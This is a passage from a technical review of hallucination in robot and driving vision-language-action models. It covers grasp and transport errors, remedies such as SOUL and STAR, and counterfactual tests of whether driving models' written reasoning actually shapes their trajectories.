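The large gains came from blocking invalid actions and searching. Writing the scene down did not help by itself, since the model did no better when it planned freely from the written facts than when it chose actions from images. That comparison is imperfect because the image-based version also received feedback after each action.

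Most of the remaining failures arose while the agent was building its description. Averaged over the three model sizes, these failures affected 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks, which accounts for all the failures there, and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had obtained a usable description. In a typical perceptual failure, the VLM missed a fork that blended into a tabletop, so the planner had no fork to plan with. The agent does not look again while it carries out a plan, and the plan is guaranteed to work only if the description is correct and the rules match the world.

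### Whether a written scene makes errors easier to catch

Engineers can inspect a written scene more directly than a network's internal numbers. A short program could check every object in a plan against the scene's object list, and would catch all the objects that HEAL counts as invented. Albinhassan and colleagues' planner applies a stricter version of this check as it writes the plan.

Such a check compares one piece of text with another, so it cannot establish whether the list is true. A person reading "closed dishwasher" in a kitchen description would have no reason to doubt it without looking at the kitchen. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the list has no line about the missing fork to inspect.

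Making the planner follow the list also increases the effect of errors in the list. If the VLM misses the fork, a planner that follows the list cannot complete the task. A planner that assumed a fork was there might succeed, although HEAL would count the assumption as a hallucination. The best way to handle an object missing from the list depends on whether the planner or the list is more likely to be wrong.

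*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the scene description was the weaker part of the system. VLMs answered yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether the robot was holding a bowl, and a conventional planner used the answers as a symbolic description of the scene. This method solved 46% of tasks that involved stacking coloured blocks, against 9% for VLMs that planned directly. In a simulated household it did worse, solving 5% of tasks against 34% for direct planning.

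Each attempt at a household task needed up to 120 such answers, and a single wrong answer could ruin it. If each answer were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, the chance of getting all 120 right would be 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on some of the household questions, such as whether an object was open or within reach. The robot repeatedly attempted an impossible action when a model wrongly accepted a precondition, and the planner could reach a dead end when the model wrongly rejected one.

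Better perception does not explain direct planning's advantage. When Merler and colleagues blanked the images for one model, its direct planning still solved 24% of household tasks, the same as with images, though its success with blocks fell from 16% to 4%. Without images, the model still had the goal, the available actions and some text about objects out of view. Ordinary expectations about homes were apparently enough for the household tasks it could solve. Those expectations would be least reliable in an unusual home.

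These results are compatible with the neurosymbolic agent's success. That agent needed only the facts relevant to its goal and could move closer or handle an object to check them, whereas Merler and colleagues asked about everything visible from the current viewpoint. The models and tasks also differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each difference mattered.

Another option is to keep the uncertainty in the scene description. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) extracts a probability for each fact from the VLM, keeps the scenes whose probability is above a cut-off, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. If the dishwasher might be open or closed, the robot needs a plan that succeeds either way. But the probabilities come from the same VLM that may have mistaken a cupboard for a dishwasher. If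 it assigns 99% probability to that mistake, the true scene may fall below the cut-off, and the robot will plan for the false one.

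## How robot policies act on states that do not exist

A planner that works in words leaves a scene description that an engineer can check. Apart from the driving models that write out their reasoning, a VLA usually leaves only its movements. At each step it computes:

action = policy(images, robot state, instruction)

The *policy* is the trained network. The robot state comes from *proprioception*, the robot's measurements of its own body. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) represent an arm's state with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for how far it is open, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).

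The output is usually a short sequence of movements, or *action chunk*. In the version of π0.5, a widely studied VLA, tested by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the model predicts ten movements, the robot carries out the first five, and the model then predicts ten more from new images. π0.5 produces each chunk by *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a movement:

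new chunk = old chunk + step size × direction

The network computes the direction from the images, the instruction and the unfinished chunk. It never has to produce a statement such as "the gripper is holding the bowl", so only the robot's behaviour can reveal an error.

### An empty gripper on its way to the stove

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define *state hallucination* as behaviour in which a VLA keeps acting on a robot-object state that it has not achieved. They distinguish three kinds:

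- In a *grasp hallucination*, the gripper closes in free space without touching the target. If it touches the object and slips, that is an ordinary failure.
- In a *transport hallucination*, the gripper stays closed after a failed grasp and moves towards the destination without the object.
- In a *place hallucination*, the gripper opens at the destination without holding the object.

One of their test tasks is to put a bowl on a stove. Suppose the arm comes down three centimetres short of the bowl.

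1. The gripper closes on air.
2. The next images show the bowl still on the table, while the gripper reading has fallen to 0. In the training demonstrations, a closed gripper at this spot nearly always came just before a lift. If the policy gives that reading more weight than the images, it lifts.
3. The arm moves towards the stove. With every chunk, the robot state looks more like the middle of a normal delivery, and the bowl may drop out of the wrist camera's view.
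4. The gripper opens above the stove and the arm withdraws, leaving the bowl on the table.

At step 2, the policy had two clues that the grasp had failed. One was the bowl in the image. The other was the gripper reading, since a gripper holding the rim of a bowl cannot close completely. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) uses the gripper reading to label grasps, counting an object as held only if the gripper stops before closing completely.

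Later images may be harder to interpret. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) points out that a model without memory cannot tell from one picture of an empty gripper whether the robot placed the object, dropped it or never picked it up. When an object slipped in transit, the VLMs in its experiments consistently treated the placement as successful and went on to the next subtask.

Some policies give the gripper reading far more weight than the image. *VREgo* (2026) tested one policy at each of the 155 points in a trial where it chose new movements. When the researchers reversed the gripper's reported state, the policy's next gripper command also reversed in 146 cases. Redrawing the gripper in the image or blanking the image did not change the command.

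Lu and colleagues explain how training can produce this. While a gripper closes, only a few pixels change in the camera image, but the gripper reading moves from 1 to 0. Using the reading reduces the training error faster, so the visual part of the network learns less. To test this, they ran a vision-only policy on an assembly task and replaced ten steps of its movements with those of a policy that also used proprioception. The swap did little harm while the arm was moving steadily, but noticeable harm when the arm had to locate its next target.

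Removing the robot state does not solve the problem. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports that a VLA without it succeeded in only 2–44% of attempts, depending on the task set. When the researchers restarted its failed attempts from the moment of the grasp, the full policy completed 91.7% of them, while the policy without the robot state completed 5.6%.

How much a policy relies on images rather than the robot state also varies widely, so the *VREgo* policy may be an extreme case. In *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) blanked the images and the robot state in turn and measured how much the action changed. For the X-VLA model, the images accounted for 30% of the combined effect in one simulated benchmark and 93% in another.

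### How often it happens

Lee and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on tabletop tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, and tested π0.5 in simulated kitchens. The simulators record whether the gripper is touching or holding an object, so labeling does not require guessing what the policy perceived. They sorted the attempts, or *rollouts*, into clean successes (no hallucination), hallucination failures (at least one hallucination) and other failures. Their totals imply a fourth group, in which the robot hallucinated but still completed the task.

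OpenVLA hallucinated in 70% of rollouts and π0.5 in 40%. OpenVLA still succeeded in about 14% of those rollouts and π0.5 in about 7%, compared with 53% and 65% when they did not hallucinate. Part of this gap may arise because difficult scenes cause both hallucinations and failures.

Most of the hallucinations were empty grasps, which are weak evidence of false perception. The policy may have aimed badly, and if it then reopens the gripper and tries again, it is responding to the true state. In *RoboHarness-RL*, for example, extra training by trial and error barely changed the number of failed episodes in which the gripper closed without holding anything (20 before, 18 after). But on starting positions where both versions failed, the policy made 3.2 attempts per episode after the extra training, up from 2.4, and neither version falsely declared success.

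Moving to the destination while carrying nothing is much stronger evidence that a policy is acting on a state that does not exist. OpenVLA did this in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 7.6%, a far larger difference than in their overall hallucination rates.

### When the policy has located the object

Even a movement that looks like a clear perceptual error may have another cause. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated table and told the robot to pick it up. The arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on empty space. The researchers class this as a perceptual hallucination, and conclude that the policy was replaying a memorised movement without checking that the object was there.

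Zhang, Li and colleagues studied a similar case, in which the object had moved. They measured the attention from the words naming the object to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Attention in the older π0 did not follow the bottle. Yet both models usually sent the arm to where the requested object had stood in training.

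The researchers then blocked one of two routes from the instruction to the action. On the first route, the instruction affects how the model processes the image, and the processed image guides the arm. The second route bypasses the image.

| Connections in π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| All intact | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

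So π0.5 had located the moved object at least some of the time and was using that information, but the direct route often overrode it. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked. The image and the memorised position agree in those scenes, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict. In a related result, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that policies given changed instructions retained recoverable information about the new target but often failed to switch to it.

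These results make the attention patterns that Lee and colleagues reported harder to interpret. In clean successes, OpenVLA and π0.5 concentrated their attention on the gripper and the target object just before events such as a grasp. In hallucination failures, they attended less to those regions and more to the background. The policy may have lost track of the object and then missed it. Weak attention could also result from an arm that is already in the wrong place, because Zhang, Li and colleagues found that π0.5, while computing its movements, attends less to an object as the gripper gets further from it.

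### Training the hallucination out

Lee and colleagues' remedy, SOUL, changes the policy's internal features. They first trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of 4,096 features, of which only 100 are active at a time. For each feature in each region of the image, such as the gripper or the bowl, they recorded its peak during a rollout and averaged the peaks by outcome. They then computed a score:

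hallucination score = average in hallucination failures − ½ × (average in clean successes + average in other failures)

Subtracting the other failures helps exclude features that accompany failure of any kind. After adjusting the score further, the researchers chose five feature-region pairs to suppress and five pairs linked to clean success to strengthen. They then trained small add-on weights for the policy to make both changes.

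| Share of rollouts | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 16.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% | 52.4% |
| Success despite hallucination | 10.0% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Hallucination failure | 60.0% | 38.0% | 37.1% | 21.0% |
| Other failure | 14.0% | 4.0% | 21.0% | 24.7% |
| Any grasp hallucination | 70.0% | 44.0% | 39.0% | 22.9% |
| Any transport hallucination | 38.0% | 20.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
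| Any place hallucination | 16.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

SOUL raised OpenVLA's overall success rate from 26% to 58% and π0.5's from 41.9% to 54.3%. A cruder method, which trained the policy to avoid every movement it had made in hallucination failures, left OpenVLA with no successes. On a real robot arm, over 50 rollouts split between the two models, SOUL raised clean success by an average of 20 percentage points and cut hallucination failures by 22 points.

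SOUL may do more to prevent empty grasps than to help a policy notice them. Before the change, OpenVLA had 38 transport hallucinations for every 70 grasp hallucinations, or 54%. Afterwards it had 20 for every 44, or 45%. For π0.5, the ratio fell from 19% to 17%. These ratios are rough, because a transport hallucination can also follow a grasp that touched the object and slipped. The samples may also be small, since all the OpenVLA figures are multiples of 2%, which would fit just 50 rollouts. Still, after an empty grasp, the policies seem to carry on almost as often as before.

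### Steering with the arm's own motion

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, try to keep visual information from fading inside the network, without retraining it. They covered the target object in the image with a flat colour and measured how much each layer's output changed:

object awareness = size of the change ÷ size of the original output

In π0.5, this score rose through the early and middle layers and fell in the late layers, which are closest to the movement commands. The researchers inferred that the late layers lose some of the visual evidence collected earlier.

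Each layer in such a network adds an update to a running result. In the last third of the layers, STAR replaces each update with a blend:

blended update = β × previous blended update + (1 − β) × this layer's update

A larger β carries more information forward from earlier layers. STAR sets β between 0.25 and 0.55 based on the gripper's recent motion. It raises β when the gripper moves steadily in a straight line and lowers it when the gripper turns or abruptly changes speed, because the policy may then be making a fine adjustment that blending would disturb.

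| Model and benchmark | Success without STAR | Success with STAR |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5, SimplerEnv | 41.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 30.3% | 36.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5, LIBERO-PRO | 40.3% | 43.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-PRO | 48.2% | 50.1% |

The average gain is 4.0 percentage points. The motion signal seems to matter, since OpenVLA's success fell to 27.8% when Zhao and colleagues kept the blending but removed the signal. On a real robot told to put a pear in a bowl, STAR succeeded in 19 of 40 trials and the unmodified policy in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

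Zhao and colleagues did not count state hallucinations, so it is unclear whether STAR reduces them. The gains for π0.5 came mostly from tasks with changed goals. Its success rate fell from 9.2% to 7.2% on tasks where objects had swapped places, which should test visual grounding most directly. STAR also accounts for only the gripper's position and orientation, which can be the same whether or not the gripper is holding a bowl.

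### Impossible movements with perfect perception

Better perception would not prevent every bad movement. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define an *action hallucination* as a movement that breaks a physical or environmental limit, such as a path through a solid obstacle or a reach beyond the joints' range. They write f(s, a) = 1 if movement a is possible from the true state s, and f(s, a) = 0 if it is not. A policy that turns random noise Z into movements then has a hallucination rate of:

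H(s) = P[ f(s, policy(s, Z)) = 0 ]

The policy in this formula receives the true state s, so its perception is perfect and any remaining hallucinations must come from how it generates movements. Soh and Lim identify three barriers that can cause these movements to fail.

The *topological barrier* arises when the safe movements fall into separate groups. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or the right, but any path within 30 cm of the centre line hits it. Suppose also that Z is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution. In flow matching and similar methods, a small change in Z makes only a small change in the path. If one value of Z sends the robot left and another sends it right, some values in between must send it into the island.

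The size of this risk depends on how sharply the policy switches. Let the forbidden gap be 2W wide, and let the path shift by at most L for each unit of Z. Crossing the gap then takes up a stretch of Z at least 2W/L long. If left and right are equally likely, the stretch is centred on zero, where the bell curve is highest, so:

H ≥ P(−W/L < Z < W/L)

With W = 30 cm and an invented L of 300 cm, the robot would choose a path into the island at least 8% of the time. If L were ten times larger, the minimum would be 0.8%, and it stays above zero for any finite L. Soh and Lim prove a more general version, for noise with many dimensions and any number of routes.

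More training data cannot remove this risk as long as the policy uses both routes and its path varies smoothly with the noise. An engineer could train the policy to always go left, which would give up a useful route, or have another part of the system choose a side before the policy computes the path.

The *precision barrier* applies to tasks with little room for error. Soh and Lim describe a grasp on a mug with seven numbers, but good side grasps can vary only in height and in angle around the mug. The volume of acceptable grasps therefore shrinks with the fifth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance leaves 1/32 of the volume. To keep succeeding, the policy must concentrate its outputs in this smaller volume, which is easier when it generates the movement in many small refinement steps.

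The *horizon barrier* is the compounding of errors over many steps, as with the household planner's 120 yes-or-no answers. If the chance of a useful movement at each step is never above γ, the chance of completing T steps in a row is at most γᵀ.

Soh and Lim's proofs show that such failures must occur under these assumptions, but not how often they occur in working robots. They tested the first two barriers on synthetic data, with two-dimensional movements and simplified mug grasps, not on a robot. A separate safety controller might block an impossible command before the motors carry it out.

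Soh and Lim's term "action hallucination" overlaps little with Lee and colleagues' term. An arm that moves to the stove with nothing in its grip breaks no physical limit, so its movement is not an action hallucination. Soh and Lim would call the whole attempt a *plan hallucination*, which includes any sequence of movements that fails to reach the goal. Conversely, a robot that steers into an island commits an action hallucination even if it has the island's position exactly right.

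Robotics papers may therefore use "hallucination" for failures that do not involve misperception, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Better vision could help a policy that loses track of the bowl, but it would do little for π0.5 when a memorised position overrides its visual input, and nothing for the robot at the island. An external check on whether the gripper is holding anything would catch an empty grasp whatever its cause.

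## When a false scene description changes a car's trajectory

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) introduced perceptual errors into a simulated car to study how they affect its motion. The car contains no language model. Its perception software sends the planner a list of nearby vehicles and their positions, and the researchers altered this list before it arrived. The planner has no camera images to compare with the list, so it bases its decisions on the list, including any errors.

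### Errors the planner cannot check

Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of a car approaching a junction without traffic lights. Five other cars, which have right of way, cross from the left at up to 54 km/h. The planner predicts when each will be in the junction, chooses the closest gap it can reach without speeding, and sets the throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap. A little over half of the simulations included one of six kinds of error.

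| Error | What the planner receives | Collision odds, relative to no added error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | A list without one of the crossing cars | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | A list without any car inside a strip 40–60° wide | 4.9 times |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5–25° | 2.5 times |
| Phantom | A list with a car that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Delay | A list that is about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.8 times |
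| Linear drift | Distances to the junction multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. The baseline odds were about 0.01, or roughly one collision per hundred runs, so a missed vehicle raised the risk to around five or six in a hundred. For linear drift, the data are compatible with anything from a modest fall in the odds to nearly a tripling.

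The paper calls all six errors hallucinations, although the two most dangerous are omissions. When a car is deleted from the list, the planner may drive into a gap that does not exist. A phantom should usually make the car wait, because it fills a real gap. Phantoms still doubled the odds of a collision, perhaps because the car changed speed for them and then met real traffic at a worse moment. The table probably understates the harm from phantoms, because it counts only collisions, not runs in which the car stopped and never crossed.

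Much of the effect depended on the geometry of this one junction. Rotating the positions 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no detectable effect. Errors involving the first crossing car raised the odds sixfold, but the same errors involving the third car cut them to about a quarter. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no clear difference, but a delay of 0.58 seconds, in which a car at 54 km/h travels 8.7 metres, tripled the odds.

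The averages also combine rare errors with frequent ones. The researchers set the probability of an error at five levels from 1% to 50%. At 1% and 5%, the collision odds did not differ detectably from the baseline, and at 50% they were 8.5 times as high. In half the error conditions, each run had the error either throughout or not at all. At the 1% level, nearly all of those runs therefore had no added error, so the averages in the table understate the danger when an error is present.

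The study's other measure, how close the car came to the nearest crossing vehicle, is less trustworthy. The average distance fell from 8.62 metres in the baseline to 7.02 metres in the error conditions. Where the software decided once per run, it fell by 1.73 metres, even though the error should have been present in only about 18% of runs. For errors alone to cause that drop, they would have to shorten the distance by an average of about 9.6 metres (1.73 ÷ 0.18) in each affected run, which is more than the 8.62-metre baseline. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds do not have this problem, since they match the baseline when errors are rare and rise as errors become common.

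Missed vehicles also appear in reports of real incidents, but we can't estimate a collision rate for cars in general from those reports or this simulation. The simulation uses a deliberately simple planner, and a more cautious one might slow down when a car disappears from the list and then reappears.

### Why agreement between words and driving is not enough

Alpamayo's trajectory decoder receives both the camera images and the written trace, so a false sentence in the trace does not necessarily change the car's path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that a model can produce a sensible explanation and a sensible trajectory even if the explanation did not cause the trajectory. It recommends testing for a causal link by intervening on the trace. Deleting a critical object from the trace should change the trajectory in a predictable way.

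Models' answers to written questions suggest that describing a road well and deciding well are partly separate skills. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked general-purpose VLMs 6,650 questions about driving photographs. For two Qwen models whose results it shows in detail, scores on recognising objects and scenes correlated only weakly with scores on choosing a safe action, mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. However, none of these models was driving, and a weak correlation cannot show what caused any one decision.

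Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, carried out the kind of intervention that the survey recommends. The researchers, from Uber's autonomous vehicle lab, compared three models in CARLA, a driving simulator:

- ORION answers three questions in words: what the scene is like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. Its language model then condenses the images and answers into a signal that another network turns into a trajectory.
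- Alpamayo R1 writes a single sentence, such as an instruction to stop for a pedestrian. Its decoder draws on the image features and on the language model's internal record of the sentence.
- Alpamayo 1.5 has the same design, but NVIDIA gave it further training to make its actions match its words.

ORION learned to drive from CARLA images. The Alpamayo models learned from real roads, so the simulator's graphics are unfamiliar to them.

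First, the researchers measured how often the traces described something that was not there. Three language models labelled each trace by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a human's on a sample of 200. The ranges in the table show how the rate varied with the car's distance from the pedestrian or vehicle.

| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
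| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 50–72% | 19–21% | 17–19% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 32–55% | 2–3% | 2–4% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 2–39% | 0–40% | 1–22% |
| Stopped car blocking the lane | 0–31% | 0% | 0% |

ORION mostly invented vehicles. Its figures would be higher if the researchers had not excluded one phantom car that it kept reporting 30 metres ahead. When a car was stopped in the next lane, the Alpamayo models more often invented behaviour for it, such as overtaking.

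When a pedestrian stood in ORION's lane 10–20 metres ahead, only 25% of its traces mentioned the person, compared with about 75% for each Alpamayo model. When a traffic light less than 10 metres away was red and ORION's trace mentioned it, the trace gave the right colour only 54% of the time. The researchers inspected traces by hand and found internal contradictions in about 14% of ORION's, compared with under 0.2% of Alpamayo's.

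Yet ORION's driving matched its text better than Alpamayo 1.5's did. ORION's speed changes agreed with its stated intention at least 74% of the time in every scene and distance range. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement dropped as low as 13% when the car was 10–20 metres from a stopped vehicle. Much of this disagreement arose because the car had already slowed to a crawl while the text still included an instruction to slow down.

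A model's words and movement can agree even when neither affects the other, because the images may lead it both to write "slow down" and to slow down. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that ORION is the model whose words control its driving.

### Replacing the words

To separate these possibilities, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text and kept the images the same. As a control, they put each model's own text through the same replacement procedure. The trajectory changed only by tiny rounding differences, so the effects of other texts come from the texts themselves, not the procedure.

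On an empty city street, researchers repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 a sentence telling it to stop for a stationary car in its lane. The model's predicted position two seconds ahead moved back by an average of 39 centimetres. The effect grew when the simulated car drove the altered trajectories. It trailed an unaltered run by 2.1 metres after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres after 4 seconds, and 20.1 metres, about a third of the route, after 5.9 seconds. Each new plan started from the lower speed that the previous one had produced, and the false sentence again told the model to stop. When the sentence described an invented pedestrian instead, the car fell 14.9 metres behind.

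Braking for a car that isn't there could cause a rear-end collision. Failing to brake for a real obstacle can be worse, so the researchers also placed real obstacles on the road and repeatedly told the model that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote its own text instead, it stopped every time.

| Real obstacle | Crashes with "road is clear" text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 |
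| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the model's visual input when the obstacle is visually marginal, but not when it dominates the view. The contrast between pedestrian and car is large enough to take seriously despite the small number of trials. The two pedestrian positions differ by a single crash, which could easily be chance. Even four crashes out of four are compatible with a true crash rate as low as about 40%.

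These trials also forced the same false claim on the model at every step. Without this intervention, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a pedestrian in its lane in 76–86% of traces. If its omissions occurred at random, a true claim would soon follow most false ones and the car could start braking. A run of omissions caused by one poor view would be closer to the experiment.

In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 generated the false text itself. On an empty suburban street in the simulator, it described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, got stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with the sentence about a clear road, it finished every time. This is the study's most direct evidence that a driving model's own confabulated perception can determine what the car does. The test does not fully isolate the effect of the invented obstacles, because the replacement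 sentence also included an instruction to accelerate. A neutral sentence about an empty road would have isolated that effect better.

ORION reacted to text very differently. The researchers took a trace that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it throughout another run. The trace described a clear street with one car in the distance and recommended staying in the lane, without telling the car to brake. Inserting it still shortened the predicted path in 82% of steps, by an average of 44 centimetres over three seconds.

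The researchers then shuffled the words into a meaningless order, and the path still got shorter in 81% of steps, by 43 centimetres. Replacing the whole trace with repetitions of the word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's descriptions of that street, shortened the path by 85 centimetres. When they told ORION that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and that it should stop, it sped up, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. It also sped up when they invented an animal or a red light.

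So ORION's text does change its driving, but not because of what the text means. The good agreement between its text and its driving must come mostly from the images, which influence both. Unfamiliarity with the simulator cannot explain this result, since ORION's training data came from CARLA.

### Testing Alpamayo on familiar roads

Alpamayo could process images poorly in an unfamiliar simulator and so rely on text more than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their Alpamayo effect sizes as upper bounds. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 349 recorded driving events in the format NVIDIA built the Alpamayo models for. It also tests ORION and a fourth model, AutoVLA.

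The researchers edited each model's own trace. One edit rewrote the decision, changing "nudge left" around a truck on the right to "nudge right" around a truck on the left. Another negated the decision, and a third replaced it with one from a different scene. They also tried deleting the text and replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length.

Any change in wording might shift a trajectory slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. To correct for this, the researchers also had a language model paraphrase each trace, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

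effect of edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories, one produced with the altered text and the other with the model's own text. Suppose rewriting the decision moves the trajectory by 1.0 metre, and paraphrasing it moves the trajectory by 0.4 metres. The change in meaning then accounts for 0.6 metres. A negative result means the rewrite moved the trajectory less than the paraphrase did.

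For scale, blanking the camera images moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by an average of 3.28 metres. The table gives the effect of each text change as a percentage of the same model's response to blank images.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler text | Decision borrowed | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
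| AutoVLA | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| ORION | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% |

The ORION row comes from a different set of real driving scenes, because ORION does not use the Alpamayo format.

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of meaning. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its content did. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This finding, which comes from different edits and real photographs, supports the shuffled-word result.

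In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the decision moved the end of the planned path by 1.6–2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did. Manalu and colleagues describe this coupling as weak, which it is compared with the effect of blank images, but removing a car's sight is an extreme comparison. Depending on the direction, a shift of 1.6–2.1 metres could make the car hit a parked car it would otherwise have passed. The measure covers only how far apart the edited and original paths were, not whether the edited path was more dangerous.

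Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had almost no more effect on the planned trajectory than paraphrasing it. In these scenes, the images and the car's recent motion were apparently enough to produce nearly the same plan. Only changing the decision stated in the text made a clear difference. It is therefore unclear how much the model gains by reading its own text as it drives. In NVIDIA's comparison, a reasoning model left the road less often than a model that produced only trajectories, but the two were trained separately. Some of the benefit could come from learning to reason during training, and some from the text itself in situations too rare to noticeably affect an average over ordinary scenes.

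### Whether the words follow the scene

The KAIST researchers also changed the images and let the models write new traces. When a model had named an object as the reason for its action, they erased that object from the camera frames, along with its shadow and reflections. They discarded cases in which something still revealed the object, such as the glow of a tail light on the road. This left 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

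None of the new traces treated the erased object as still present. This is encouraging, because a model that relied on its expectations might have kept mentioning a pedestrian who had been erased. But the test covered only objects that the researchers could find in the original images, so it doesn't show whether the models avoid inventing objects. Alpamayo 1.5's imaginary speed bumps, for example, would not have qualified, because there was nothing to erase.

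The trajectories did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the researchers erased the truck, the model's text described a nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

Such mismatches also occur in unedited scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's output described a leftward or rightward movement in 155 scenes, and the path ended on the described side in 71 of them (46%). For Alpamayo R1, the figure was 59 of 121 (49%). Both rates are close to chance. The typical end points of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories were one centimetre apart.

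These figures may exaggerate how often the car's trajectory contradicted its text, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction only by where the trajectory ended. Alpamayo often writes "nudge", which can mean moving slightly around an obstacle and then returning to the middle of the lane. If the road bends left, a car that nudges right around a barrier may still finish to the left of where it started. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane as the car passes the obstacle would be a fairer test. But the researchers also inspected individual cases by hand and found real mismatches, so the end-point measure probably does not explain every reported mismatch.

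AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in the other. This agreement does not mean that the text determined the trajectory, since rewriting the stated decision had less effect than deleting the text. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may lead it both to write "left" and to turn left, so its high agreement could have the same kind of explanation as ORION's.

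### A scene in which false text did nothing

One experiment seems to contradict the others. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 a scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced its reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, the light has turned red and the car must brake, the car should accelerate, it should turn left, or it should turn right. The five trajectories stayed together, though they should have spread apart if the text had affected them.

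The researchers then hid the images, the record of the car's recent motion, or both. Alpamayo 1.5's five trajectories still did not separate, even when the text was the only one of the three inputs left. In OpenREAD, another driving model, the text had no effect when images were available, some effect when they were hidden, and a strong effect when the motion record was hidden too.

Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5 is essentially decorative. They present the result as an existence proof, since one scene is not enough to establish that conclusion. Surprisingly, the model ignored an emergency instruction even when it had no images and no record of its own motion, although it was trained to act on its text. Perhaps the altered text never reached the part of the model that produces the trajectory. Testing a scene where changing the text was already known to change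 the trajectory would have helped to rule this out.

A broader test in *CausalDriveBench* puts the false premise in the prompt instead of the model's own reasoning. For example, the prompt asks how the car would move if the light were red, while the images show a green light. The test compares the answers with 1,000 reference trajectories for the altered scenes. ORION gave essentially the same trajectory as it did without the false premise in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 34%, but its trajectory often changed by the wrong amount or in the wrong way, and only 16.8% of its responses counted as good. Its average error was 2.70 metres on questions that changed something about the scene ahead, compared with 1.31 metres when it predicted the real trajectory.

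The researchers call the first pattern "frozen" and the second "wild-swerving", and they treat both as failures of causal reasoning. That is fair when the task is to imagine another scene, but on the road, a car may be right to ignore a sentence about a red light when its cameras show a green one. A test that gives higher scores for following the premise therefore measures almost the opposite of resistance to false text.

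### Fitting the results together

The studies agree that the meaning of ORION's text hardly affects its driving, both in the simulator where it learned to drive and on photographs of real roads. They also agree that Alpamayo 1.5 drives much the same in ordinary scenes when its text is missing, but they disagree about how much false text affects it.

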